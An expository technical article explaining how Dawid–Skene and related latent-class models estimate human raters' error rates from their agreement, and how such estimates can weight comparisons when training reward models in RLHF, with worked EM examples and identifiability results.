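# Estimating rater reliability with Dawid–Skene and latent-class models to weight human comparisons in reward learning

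## Why weight raters at all when training from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to define with rules, such as whether an answer is helpful or well written. In each comparison, one or more raters see two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better. Raters are usually paid contractors, though sometimes they are other AI models, and some read the outputs much less carefully than others. The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method published in 1979, uses only the pattern of agreement among raters to infer the unknown right answers and how often each rater gets them wrong. Several recent training methods use these reliability estimates to decide how much weight to give each rater. Whether weighting is worth the effort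 depends on how training would otherwise use the raters' choices.

### From choices to a reward model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic RLHF procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. The reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer, takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score for the output. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the original language model so that its outputs score highly. RLHF is now one of several stages of post-training. Tasks whose answers a program can check have a separate stage, and RLHF mostly handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify. For these, there is no answer key against which to mark the raters.

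The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B rises with the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives the second form. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings convert rating differences into expected results in much the same way.

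Nobody observes the scores. Developers find them by maximum likelihood: they adjust the reward model until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible. For one comparison this means making the following loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model already scores the chosen output 3 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05. If it scores the chosen output 3 lower, the loss is about 3.05. The slope of the loss matters more here than its size, because the slope determines how hard a comparison pushes the two scores apart. That push equals the probability the reward model still gives to the rejected output. A mistaken label on a clear case therefore does a lot of damage. When the reward model rightly scores the better output 3 higher, a correct label pushes with a force of 0.05, while a wrong label pushes the other way with a force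 of 0.95, about twenty times as much.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusted to include a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference between two clips. That 10% is a reliability figure, but the researchers fixed it in advance and used the same value for every rater.

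The formula also rests on assumptions about raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one set that leads to it. Each output has a single true score. Each rater judges by that score plus a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow the standard logistic distribution, a fixed bell-shaped curve. The formula therefore treats differences between raters as random noise around a shared scale, with the same spread for everyone. Sun and colleagues also point out that each output in reward modelling typically appears in only one comparison, whereas a public chatbot leaderboard they describe ranks 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. If a pair is mislabelled, there are usually no other comparisons of the same two outputs to correct the error, so the reward model can correct for it only by generalising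 from similar pairs.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to do this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). The reinforcement-learning step has a known best solution, in which the reward determines how far the trained language model departs from its starting point, the reference model. Rearranging that solution gives the reward of an output as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives the output and the probability the reference model gives it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The constant β controls how far the trained model may drift. The prompt term cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry loss can apply to the language model directly. This makes training close to ordinary classification, with each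 comparison contributing one term to the loss.

### What equal treatment loses

Neither loss accounts for which rater gave a label. When several people have judged the same comparison, developers usually either pool the labels, treating each as a separate training example, or take a majority vote and train on the majority label.

A majority vote discards the margin. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that a 3–2 vote produces the same training example as a 5–0 vote. In both cases, training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's as if the label were certain.

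Pooling should handle disagreement better. With three labels for A and two for B, the loss for that comparison is smallest when the formula gives A a 60% chance, which takes a lead of only 0.41. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both treatments with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons from each of two datasets. Under both treatments, the reward models were about as decisive when raters were split as when agreement was high. On one of the datasets, pooling lowered the average probability for the preferred output from 0.79 to 0.67 on comparisons where the raters agreed, so it made the reward model more cautious even about clear cases.

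Both treatments also discard which rater gave each label. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. Their majority vote is right 79% of the time and their pooled labels are right 70% of the time, both worse than the careful rater alone. Someone who knew the three accuracies would side with the careful rater even when the other two disagreed. This knowledge wouldn't help if all three were equally accurate, so the case for weighting depends on how much raters differ. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, cite an earlier study of preference-based training that found human error rates from 12% to 37%. They add that most RLHF methods nevertheless treat the labels as if one person had given them all.

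Data collectors already weight raters crudely when they remove some raters' work, which gives those raters a weight of zero and everyone else a weight of one. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked three raters to score each output for helpfulness, added two more when the scores differed widely, and kept the three scores closest to each other. Their vendor removed the work of raters it considered untrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped about 10% of the samples because the raters still differed too much. Altogether, these steps removed roughly half of all the labels.

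Agreement on helpfulness rose over this process from 0.47 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The collectors had also clarified their guidelines, which must account for some of the rise. But keeping only the three closest of five scores raises agreement by itself, and that part of the rise is no evidence that the remaining labels are more accurate.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up release, went further. Its annotators rated their preference between two outputs directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If a comparison has the labels −3, −1, 2 and 3, the filtering procedure keeps the three closest, −1, 2 and 3, then drops the comparison because even those are too far apart. It also drops comparisons whose average rounds to zero, which make up 22% of the samples. This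 suits a developer who wants clean training data, but it removes the comparisons on which people disagreed.

### Error or difference of preference

Raters often disagree, even when a developer has selected and instructed them carefully. About 40 contractors supplied the data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that those who labelled the training set agreed with each other 73% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. The majority label of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

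Two different accounts fit these numbers, and an agreement rate cannot show which is correct. In the first, raters make errors. Every comparison has a right answer that all raters try to give, and each rater gives it about 83% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72% of the time. In the second, raters make no errors but have different preferences. On each comparison, 83% of people prefer one output and 17% prefer the other, so two people drawn at random again agree 72% of the time. If the researchers judge as the raters do, both accounts also predict that the majority of three raters will match a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%.

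However, disagreement from error and disagreement from preference call for opposite treatment. Giving less weight to a rater who keeps departing from the others improves the reward model if the disagreement is error, but if it is preference, this takes influence away from people because their taste is unusual. The conflict is sharpest on a contested comparison, where two groups of raters sincerely prefer different answers and a reliability estimate may simply reflect which group was larger.

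There is evidence for each reading. In the summary project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Much of their disagreement therefore came from things one of them had overlooked, though people may also give way to each other in discussion.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between raters reflects individual taste. They read samples of comparisons on which raters had disagreed and sorted the likely causes, allowing more than one per comparison. They judged that differences in length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the outputs in 14% and 24%. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on their own reading of the texts, since nobody asked the raters for their reasons. When two answers differ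 in length, a rater could have sincerely preferred either one, but could also have been in a hurry. Wang, Dong and their colleagues, who filtered heavily for agreement, also grant that raters may disagree because their preferences differ and not only because they misunderstand the task.

### The data these methods need

Estimating a rater's reliability requires several raters on each comparison, because a lone label can't be compared with another rater's. It also requires knowing which labels came from the same person, since a single disagreement reveals little about either rater, and only a record over many comparisons shows who tends to disagree with the others. An anonymous ID for each rater is enough.

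MultiPref meets both needs. It contains 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, from 227 raters whose identifiers are public. Raters gave about 184 labels each on average, although some labelled very few comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the four labels come from experts and two from ordinary crowd raters. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs by Zhang and colleagues' definition, which excludes mild differences of opinion.

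The HelpSteer2 disagreement set has 11,824 pairs, each labeled by three to five raters, and includes the disputed samples that the original release left out. Raters disagreed on 24% of the pairs. The set has no rater identifiers, so to estimate reliability, Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in, which gave them six "annotators". Different people from the roughly 1,000 who worked on HelpSteer2 filled each position, so a reliability estimate for a position is an average over those people. Real identifiers would also have been of limited help, because HelpSteer2 raters seldom worked on the same samples as one another.

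Such releases are rare. Huang and colleagues found very few public datasets with several labels per comparison, and Chhan and colleagues note that public datasets meant for studying diverse preferences typically lack rater identifiers on data labelled by several people. Both datasets above had only one combined label per pair until Zhang and colleagues published the individual labels with the original creators' help. NVIDIA has since released HelpSteer3, which has 40,476 comparisons with individual preferences from up to three raters on each. Cost explains much of the scarcity. With four labels per comparison, the same budget covers a quarter as many comparisons. The researchers on the summary project had measured the benefit of a three-way vote, but still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

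## How can a rater's error rate be estimated without knowing the right answers?

When several clinicians take the same patient's history, their records can differ. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, aimed to estimate each clinician's error rates for questions with several possible answers, even when the patient's true response is unavailable.

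Raters' error rates can be estimated from how often they agree with each other. In the earlier example of raters who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the careful rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the other two agree with each other only 52% of the time. Someone who saw only the votes could therefore identify the careful rater, but would need many comparisons because the gap is small.

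In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists used a standard form to grade the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them graded every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient has seven grades. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) refitted the model to these data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. They estimated that about 38% of the patients belonged in the first grade, 41% in the second, 14% in the third and 8% in the fourth. The anaesthetists' most common mistake was to be off by one grade. For 40 of the patients, the fitted model gave one grade almost all of the probability, but one of the others had a 60% chance of belonging in the second grade and a 40% chance of belonging in the first.

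The example also has limits. Dawid and Skene call their fitting procedure "slow but sure", and they ignored the weeks between the first anaesthetist's three readings. Some of their estimated probabilities came out at exactly 0 or 1, which is implausible for human judgement, but the small sample could explain this. If 8% of the 45 patients belong in the fourth grade, four of the five anaesthetists graded only three or four such patients, once each. Anyone who graded all of them correctly gets an estimated error rate of zero for that grade.

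### The model

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) calls Dawid–Skene "the canonical annotator model". The model describes how a set of votes could have arisen, using two kinds of unknown parameters. The class frequencies π_k give the share of comparisons whose latent label is k. Each rater j also has a confusion matrix, whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that the rater answers l when the latent label is k. Each row k sums to one. A perfect rater's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

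The model first assigns each comparison a latent label at random, according to the class frequencies. Each rater then answers at random, with probabilities given by the row of their own matrix for that label. The model assumes conditional independence, meaning that among comparisons with the same latent label, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. Good raters still agree often because they respond to the same label.

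Suppose for a moment that comparison i has latent label k. The probability of all the votes on it is then the product of the matching entries, one from each rater who judged it. Since nobody knows the label, the model adds up this product over every label the comparison might have, weighted by how common each label is. Multiplying across comparisons gives the likelihood, the probability of the entire set of votes:

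L(π, θ) = ∏_i Σ_k π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij),

where y_ij is rater j's answer on comparison i, and the inner product covers only the raters who judged that comparison. Raters need not all see the same comparisons. Fitting the model means finding the class frequencies and confusion matrices that make L as large as possible.

### The EM algorithm

The likelihood is awkward to maximize directly because it contains a sum over the latent labels, which makes the estimate of each rater's error rates depend on every other rater's. If the latent labels were known, the error rates could be found by counting, and Bayes' theorem would give the probability of each label if the error rates were known. The EM algorithm alternates between these two calculations.

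Let T_i(k) be the current probability that comparison i has latent label k. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, restate the original updates. The M-step, for maximization, treats the current probabilities as fractional counts:

π_k = (sum of T_i(k) over all comparisons) / (number of comparisons)

θ_j(k, l) = (sum of T_i(k) over comparisons where rater j answered l) / (sum of T_i(k) over all comparisons rater j judged)

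If a comparison has a 70% chance of having label A, it counts as 0.7 of a comparison towards the rater's row for A and 0.3 towards the row for B. The E-step, for expectation, then applies Bayes' theorem with the new numbers:

T_i(k) = π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m π_m ∏_j θ_j(m, y_ij).

The numerator is the term for label k in the likelihood, and the denominator makes the comparison's label probabilities sum to one. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

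The procedure needs a first guess at each label, and Sinha and colleagues use the usual choice, the majority vote. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, start from the share of votes for each answer, so a 2–1 vote begins as a probability of 0.67. Both starting points assume that raters are right more often than wrong. The votes alone can't establish this, because a model with the two labels swapped and every good rater treated as a bad one would fit them equally well.

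No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes, a finite run may not reach the highest likelihood, and different starting values can give different estimates.

### One accuracy per rater

The simpler one-coin model gives each rater a single probability p_j of being right, whatever the latent label. With two possible answers, the confusion matrix has p_j in both diagonal cells and 1 − p_j in the other two. This version also makes it easiest to see how to combine votes of different quality.

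Suppose the accuracies are known and some raters have voted for A and others for B. Bayes' theorem gives the odds on A as the prior odds, multiplied by p_j/(1 − p_j) for each rater who chose A and divided by p_j/(1 − p_j) for each rater who chose B. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

log-odds of A = log(π_A/π_B) + (sum of w_j over raters who chose A) − (sum of w_j over raters who chose B),

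where w_j = log(p_j/(1 − p_j)).

w_j is rater j's log-odds weight. If both labels are equally common, the first term is zero and the more probable answer is the side with more total weight. No rule can be right more often than one that picks the more probable answer on every comparison.

The result predates its use with crowds of raters. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit it to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), whose *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* asked how a group should decide when its members share a goal but differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, derived the same weights for independent voters and even prior odds. The proof assumes that the accuracies are known, whereas Dawid–Skene has to use estimates.

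Now let raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 vote A, B and B, and let both labels be equally common. If A is right, the first rater is correct and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The chance that A is right is therefore

0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8.

The first rater's vote has a weight of log 9 ≈ 2.20 and each of the others has log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the strong rater outvotes the two weak ones and A wins by 2.20 to 0.81. It would take six raters of accuracy 0.6, all voting against A, to overrule the first. The weaker votes still affect how confident we should be in A. If all three raters had chosen it, its chance of being right would have been 95%.

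A rater with an accuracy of 0.5 has a weight of zero, and a rater who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. The weight grows without limit as accuracy approaches 1. If a rater's accuracy is estimated as exactly 1, as some entries in the 1979 example are, their weight is infinite and no number of raters with finite weights can outvote them.

With more than two possible answers, the one-coin model usually assumes that a rater's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, show that with L answers, the weight for a rater who is right with probability p becomes log((L − 1)p/(1 − p)). With three answers, a rater who is right half the time gets a positive weight of log 2, because guessing would be right only a third of the time.

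When all raters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the best rule is a majority vote, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves for votes by language models. In simulations from *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), six judges made independent errors and EM learned their weights from the votes. The learned weights barely improved on a majority vote when all the judges were good, and helped more when their quality varied. Weighting matters most when there are a few experts among many raters who guess, a case Gao and Zhou (2013) describe in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*. A majority vote drowns out the experts, while the Dawid–Skene estimator can identify them if its assumptions hold.

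### One round by hand

An example with three raters and ten comparisons illustrates the algorithm. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses the one-coin model and assumes that A and B are equally often the right answer, which is reasonable if the outputs are labelled A and B at random. All three raters agree on five comparisons. Rater 3 disagrees with the other two raters on two comparisons, rater 2 on another two, and rater 1 on one.

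The algorithm starts by treating the majority answer as correct for every comparison. The M-step then estimates each rater's accuracy as the fraction of comparisons on which they agreed with the majority. Rater 1 disagreed once in ten comparisons, so their estimated accuracy is 0.9. Raters 2 and 3 each disagreed twice, so theirs is 0.8.

The E-step uses these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each answer in every comparison. In the comparison where rater 1 chose A and the others chose B, the votes have probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 if A is right and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 if B is right. The chance that B is right is therefore 0.064/0.100 = 0.64, so the majority answer is still more likely but no longer certain. The same calculation gives the other entries in the middle column below. The last column shows the values they converge to with further rounds.

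| Votes | Number of comparisons | Chance the majority is right after one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rater 3 disagrees | 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Rater 2 disagrees | 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Rater 1 disagrees | 1 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The next M-step re-estimates each rater's accuracy as the average probability that their answers are correct. For rater 1, that probability is 0.99 on each unanimous comparison, 0.90 on each of the four where one of the others disagreed, and 0.36 on the last, for an average of 0.89. Raters 2 and 3 fall to 0.76, because they no longer get full credit for the comparison on which they outvoted rater 1. Their lower accuracy makes their answer to that comparison less probable in the following E-step, which lowers their accuracy further. In the fourth round, rater 1's answer becomes the more probable one. The accuracies settle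 near 0.95, 0.72 and 0.72.

The votes support this reversal. Rater 1 agreed with each of the others on seven comparisons out of ten, while raters 2 and 3 agreed with each other on only six. The final accuracies reproduce those agreement rates exactly, unlike the first guesses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Marking raters against the majority had overstated the accuracy of raters 2 and 3, because each rater's own vote helped decide the majority. But ten comparisons are far too few to trust the result, since one different vote could have changed which rater looked most reliable.

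The example also shows why the fractional counts matter. Sinha and colleagues' faster version of the algorithm rounds each comparison to its most probable label after every E-step. On standard datasets it ran up to about eight times as fast with similar accuracy. Here it would round 0.64 up to 1 and stop after one round, because the labels would still match the majority vote.

### What the full confusion matrix adds

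A single accuracy figure can't distinguish a rater who makes scattered mistakes from one who leans towards a particular answer. Suppose a rater favours the output shown first. They choose correctly 95% of the time when the first output is better, but only 55% of the time when the second is better. If the two cases are equally common, the rater's accuracy is 75%, and the one-coin model gives all their votes a weight of log 3 ≈ 1.10.

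The full matrix gives this rater's two answers different weights. A vote for the first output is 0.95/0.45 ≈ 2.1 times as likely when that output is better, so it gets a weight of 0.75. A vote for the second output, which goes against the rater's habit, is 0.55/0.05 = 11 times as likely when that output is better, so it gets a weight of 2.40, about three times as much.

For example, Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to the answers of five dentists who looked for decay in X-rays of teeth. On 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. The fitted matrices show that the first four dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth but weaker at spotting decay, while the fifth was much better at spotting decay than at recognizing healthy teeth. A lone report of decay from the fifth dentist is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than a report from one of the others.

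Class frequencies also affect the probability that the model assigns to each label. In a worked example in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter take two categories with frequencies of 20% and 80%. Two middling raters vote for the rare category and a better one votes for the common category. The model gives the common category an 89% chance of being right, despite the majority vote. If both categories were equally common, the same votes would give it a 66% chance.

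A matrix can also describe a rater who overuses ties. Suppose a rater answers "tie" half the time whatever they see, and otherwise picks the better output four times as often as the worse one. When one output is clearly better, they pick it only 40% of the time, so a one-coin model with three answers would give them a weight of about 0.3. The full matrix treats their ties as uninformative. When they pick an output, the matrix gives their vote a weight of log 4 ≈ 1.39 in favor of that output over the other, the same as a vote from an 80% accurate rater in a two-answer task.

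Estimating a full matrix for each rater takes more data. With three possible answers, each rater has six free numbers instead of one, and rare answers leave some rows almost empty. The class-conditional model is a compromise that gives each rater a separate accuracy for every latent label but spreads the mistakes in each row evenly. Pullin and colleagues compared it with the full matrix on the anaesthetists' grades by estimating how well each model would predict the grades of a patient left out of the fit. The full matrix scored −234.0 and the simpler model −245.7, where higher is better. Pullin and colleagues describe this as a slight preference for the simpler model, but the full matrix has the better score. That makes sense for a graded scale, on which a mistake of one grade is more likely than a mistake of three.

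### The spammer score

Developers often want one number for each rater's reliability, perhaps to decide whom to keep. Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of outputs are harmless, a rater who marks everything harmless without reading it is 95% accurate.

Raykar and Yu define a spammer as a rater whose answers do not depend on the latent label. With two labels, let α be the probability that the rater answers "1" when the label is 1, and β the probability that they answer "0" when it is 0. A spammer answers "1" equally often in both cases, so α = 1 − β. The spammer score measures the distance from that condition:

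S = (α + β − 1)².

A high spammer score is good, despite the name: a spammer scores 0 and a perfect rater scores 1. A rater who marks everything harmless has one of the two probabilities at 1 and the other at 0, and so scores 0. A spammer's vote multiplies the odds by exactly one, so it has no effect in the fitted model even if nobody removes the rater.

A rater who always gives the wrong answer also scores 1, because reversing their votes recovers every label. The EM algorithm can do this if there are enough honest raters to establish which label is which. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters answer adversarially, the model cannot tell true answers from false ones.

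For C possible labels, the score compares every pair of rows in the confusion matrix:

S = (1 / (C(C − 1))) × Σ_{c<c′} Σ_k (θ(c, k) − θ(c′, k))².

If all the rows are the same, the rater's answers don't depend on the latent label and the score is zero. Dividing by C(C − 1) gives a perfect rater a score of 1, and with two labels the formula reduces to the earlier one.

The score is useful for ranking raters but should not replace the log-odds weights. In the one-coin model, raters with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 have scores of 0.64 and 0.04, which differ by a factor of 16, while their correct weights differ by a factor of about five. The score also doesn't show the direction of a bias. The rater who favoured the first output scores 0.25, the same as a rater who is right 75% of the time on both sides, even though their votes should be treated differently.

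Raykar and Yu built an algorithm that uses the score to remove spammers as it fits the model. They tested it on simulated votes from 5 good raters and up to 100 spammers on 100 items. It identified almost 90% of the spammers, while ordinary EM with a simple cut-off identified about 40%. The improvement in the estimated labels was smaller, and ordinary EM matched its accuracy when there were more items. When each rater judged only a few items, both methods and a majority vote produced labels of similar quality.

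### Adding prior knowledge

Bayesian versions of Dawid–Skene handle sparse data by adding a prior, which describes which confusion matrices are plausible before any votes are seen. A common choice, the Dirichlet distribution, acts roughly like a set of imaginary earlier answers. Pullin and colleagues' default is equivalent to about eight such answers for each latent label, 60% of them correct. If a rater has judged three comparisons with a given label and got them all right, simple counting puts their accuracy at 1, which gives them an infinite log-odds weight. If the labels were known, the prior would lower the estimate to (3 + 4.8)/(3 + 8) ≈ 0.71. After several hundred comparisons, the prior would have little effect.

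The Bayesian approach can also average over the plausible confusion matrices instead of keeping only the best-fitting ones. When Pullin and colleagues used only the best-fitting values on the anaesthetists' data, they reached the same broad conclusions as with averaging, but the probabilities were closer to 0 and 1. They consider those estimates overconfident and recommend averaging.

A fixed prior is the same for every pool of raters. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) also tests a hierarchical version that estimates from the data what a typical rater is like and how much raters vary. It pulls each rater's estimates towards the group average, strongly for raters with few answers and only slightly for those with many. This should suit preference data in which some raters label very few comparisons. Across the paper's four datasets, models that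 distinguish between raters generally did better than models that don't, although models that estimate every rater separately can overfit.

Another model in their comparison, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), has fewer parameters. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the right answer or ignores the item and answers from habit, such as always choosing the first option. The estimated probability of the first behaviour is the rater's reliability.

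Prior knowledge can also come from a few comparisons with trusted answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to combine labels from just two language models. Disagreement between two raters doesn't show which one is wrong, so the researchers set the starting class frequencies and confusion matrices using 400 human-labelled examples, and also used a prior that favoured correct answers.

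## When can the estimates be trusted?

Estimating the accuracy of two raters requires trusted answers, but with three raters the votes alone can be enough, as long as the raters make independent mistakes and mostly do better than guessing.

### From agreement to accuracy

Take comparisons with two possible answers that are equally often right, and raters who follow the one-coin model. It helps to describe each rater by b = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. If two raters' mistakes are independent, the probability that they agree is

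p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + b₁b₂)/2.

Now write the two answers as +1 and −1. The correlation between the two raters is twice their agreement rate minus one, which is b₁b₂. Three raters give three such products, and Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, combine them so that two of the unknowns cancel:

b₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃,

where C₁₂ is the correlation between raters 1 and 2.

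Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The correlations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Rater 1 has b₁ = 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for raters 2 and 3, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. In the earlier example with ten comparisons, the agreement rates were 70%, 70% and 60%. The same formula directly gives accuracies of 0.95, 0.72 and 0.72, which EM took many rounds to reach.

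With only two raters, the single correlation between their answers can't determine both accuracies. A correlation of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, two accuracies of about 0.85, or a perfect rater paired with one who is right 74% of the time. Adding raters who guess at random doesn't help, because their correlation with everyone is zero. Bonald and Combes therefore require at least three raters whose answers carry some information.

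Agreement rates alone are not enough to estimate full confusion matrices. With two possible answers, the unknowns are two numbers per rater and one class frequency. Two raters can produce four patterns of votes, whose frequencies supply three independent numbers for five unknowns. With three raters, there are eight patterns, which supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody knew in 1979 whether the votes determine the model's parameters. Later researchers proved that they do, first for the one-coin model and then for more than two answers, using the frequency of each combination of answers from three raters. Estimating these three-way frequencies takes a large number of responses, so *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) works with pairs of raters.

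### The mirrored solution

The formula gives b₁² but not the sign of b₁, which is the label-swapping problem noted earlier. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, however many comparisons there are. The same ambiguity affects rewards learned jointly with raters' accuracies. With three possible answers, there are six equivalent solutions, one for each way of renaming the labels.

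The usual way to break the tie is to assume that raters are right more often than not. Bonald and Combes need only the weaker assumption that the b's sum to more than zero. Some raters may then be worse than chance, and the method finds them because they tend to disagree with a crowd that is reliable on average.

Researchers often build the assumption into the starting values. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which combines the verdicts of language models, starts each model's accuracies at random values between 0.5 and 1. Paun and colleagues instead used about five trusted answers per class to choose the renaming of the classes that made the fitted labels most accurate. So few answers are enough because they only have to show which fitted class corresponds to which real one, and the model estimates everything else from the votes.

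### Better starting values

Even with the direction settled, EM can still stop below the highest likelihood. This can happen when a rater's estimated accuracy is exactly 0 or 1, because the E-step then treats the rater's answers as certainly wrong or certainly right, and the next M-step returns the same estimate. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou avoid this by keeping every estimate a small distance away from 0 and 1.

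Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, start EM from a rough solution that they calculate directly. The method extends the three-rater formula to full confusion matrices:

1. Divide the raters into three groups and average each group's answers, which produces three composite raters.
2. Calculate how often the composites give each combination of answers, in pairs and all three together.
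3. Solve for the composites' average confusion matrices and the class frequencies.
4. Estimate each rater's own matrix from how their answers line up with those of a composite they don't belong to.
5. Run EM from these estimates.

Statisticians call such averages of products moments, so this is a moment-based start. Its guarantee requires that every label occurs, that every rater judges some comparisons, and that each composite responds differently enough to the different labels. Within each group, the right answer must also be more common on average than any particular wrong one, though individual raters can be worse than chance.

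Given enough raters and comparisons, the method then labels every comparison correctly with high probability after one round of EM. The squared error in each row of a rater's matrix is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons with that row's label that the rater has judged. No method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

The sufficient number of comparisons can be very large because it grows with the thirteenth power of 1/σ, where σ measures how well the composites separate the labels. Halving σ multiplies that number by about 8,000. The one-coin version has much milder requirements and needs only the agreement rates between pairs of raters.

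Zhang, Chen and their colleagues simulated 100 raters and 1,000 two-answer tasks, with each rater judging about a fifth of the tasks. After one round of EM, the squared error in the confusion matrices was 0.97 from the moment-based start and 5.91 from a majority-vote start. After ten rounds, both had reached 0.96. The majority-vote start needed only a few more rounds, but the researchers could not say under what conditions it is certain to work.

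The moment-based start can also fail when the crowd is barely better than chance. Bonald and Combes simulated 50 raters: two who were right 95% of the time, two who were wrong 95% of the time, and 46 who were right 51% of the time. EM from the moment-based start mislabelled 40% of the tasks after ten rounds, close to the 47% for a majority vote. Their method, which applies the three-rater formula to the most informative pair available for each rater, mislabelled 19%. Knowing every rater's accuracy exactly would have reduced the error only to 18%.

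### How error falls with more raters

Gao and Zhou proved that the share of wrong labels falls exponentially as the number of raters on each comparison grows, and that no method can do better than an exponential fall. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, found the exact rate. For the one-coin model with a large crowd, it is roughly

share of wrong labels ≈ ∏ᵢ 2√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

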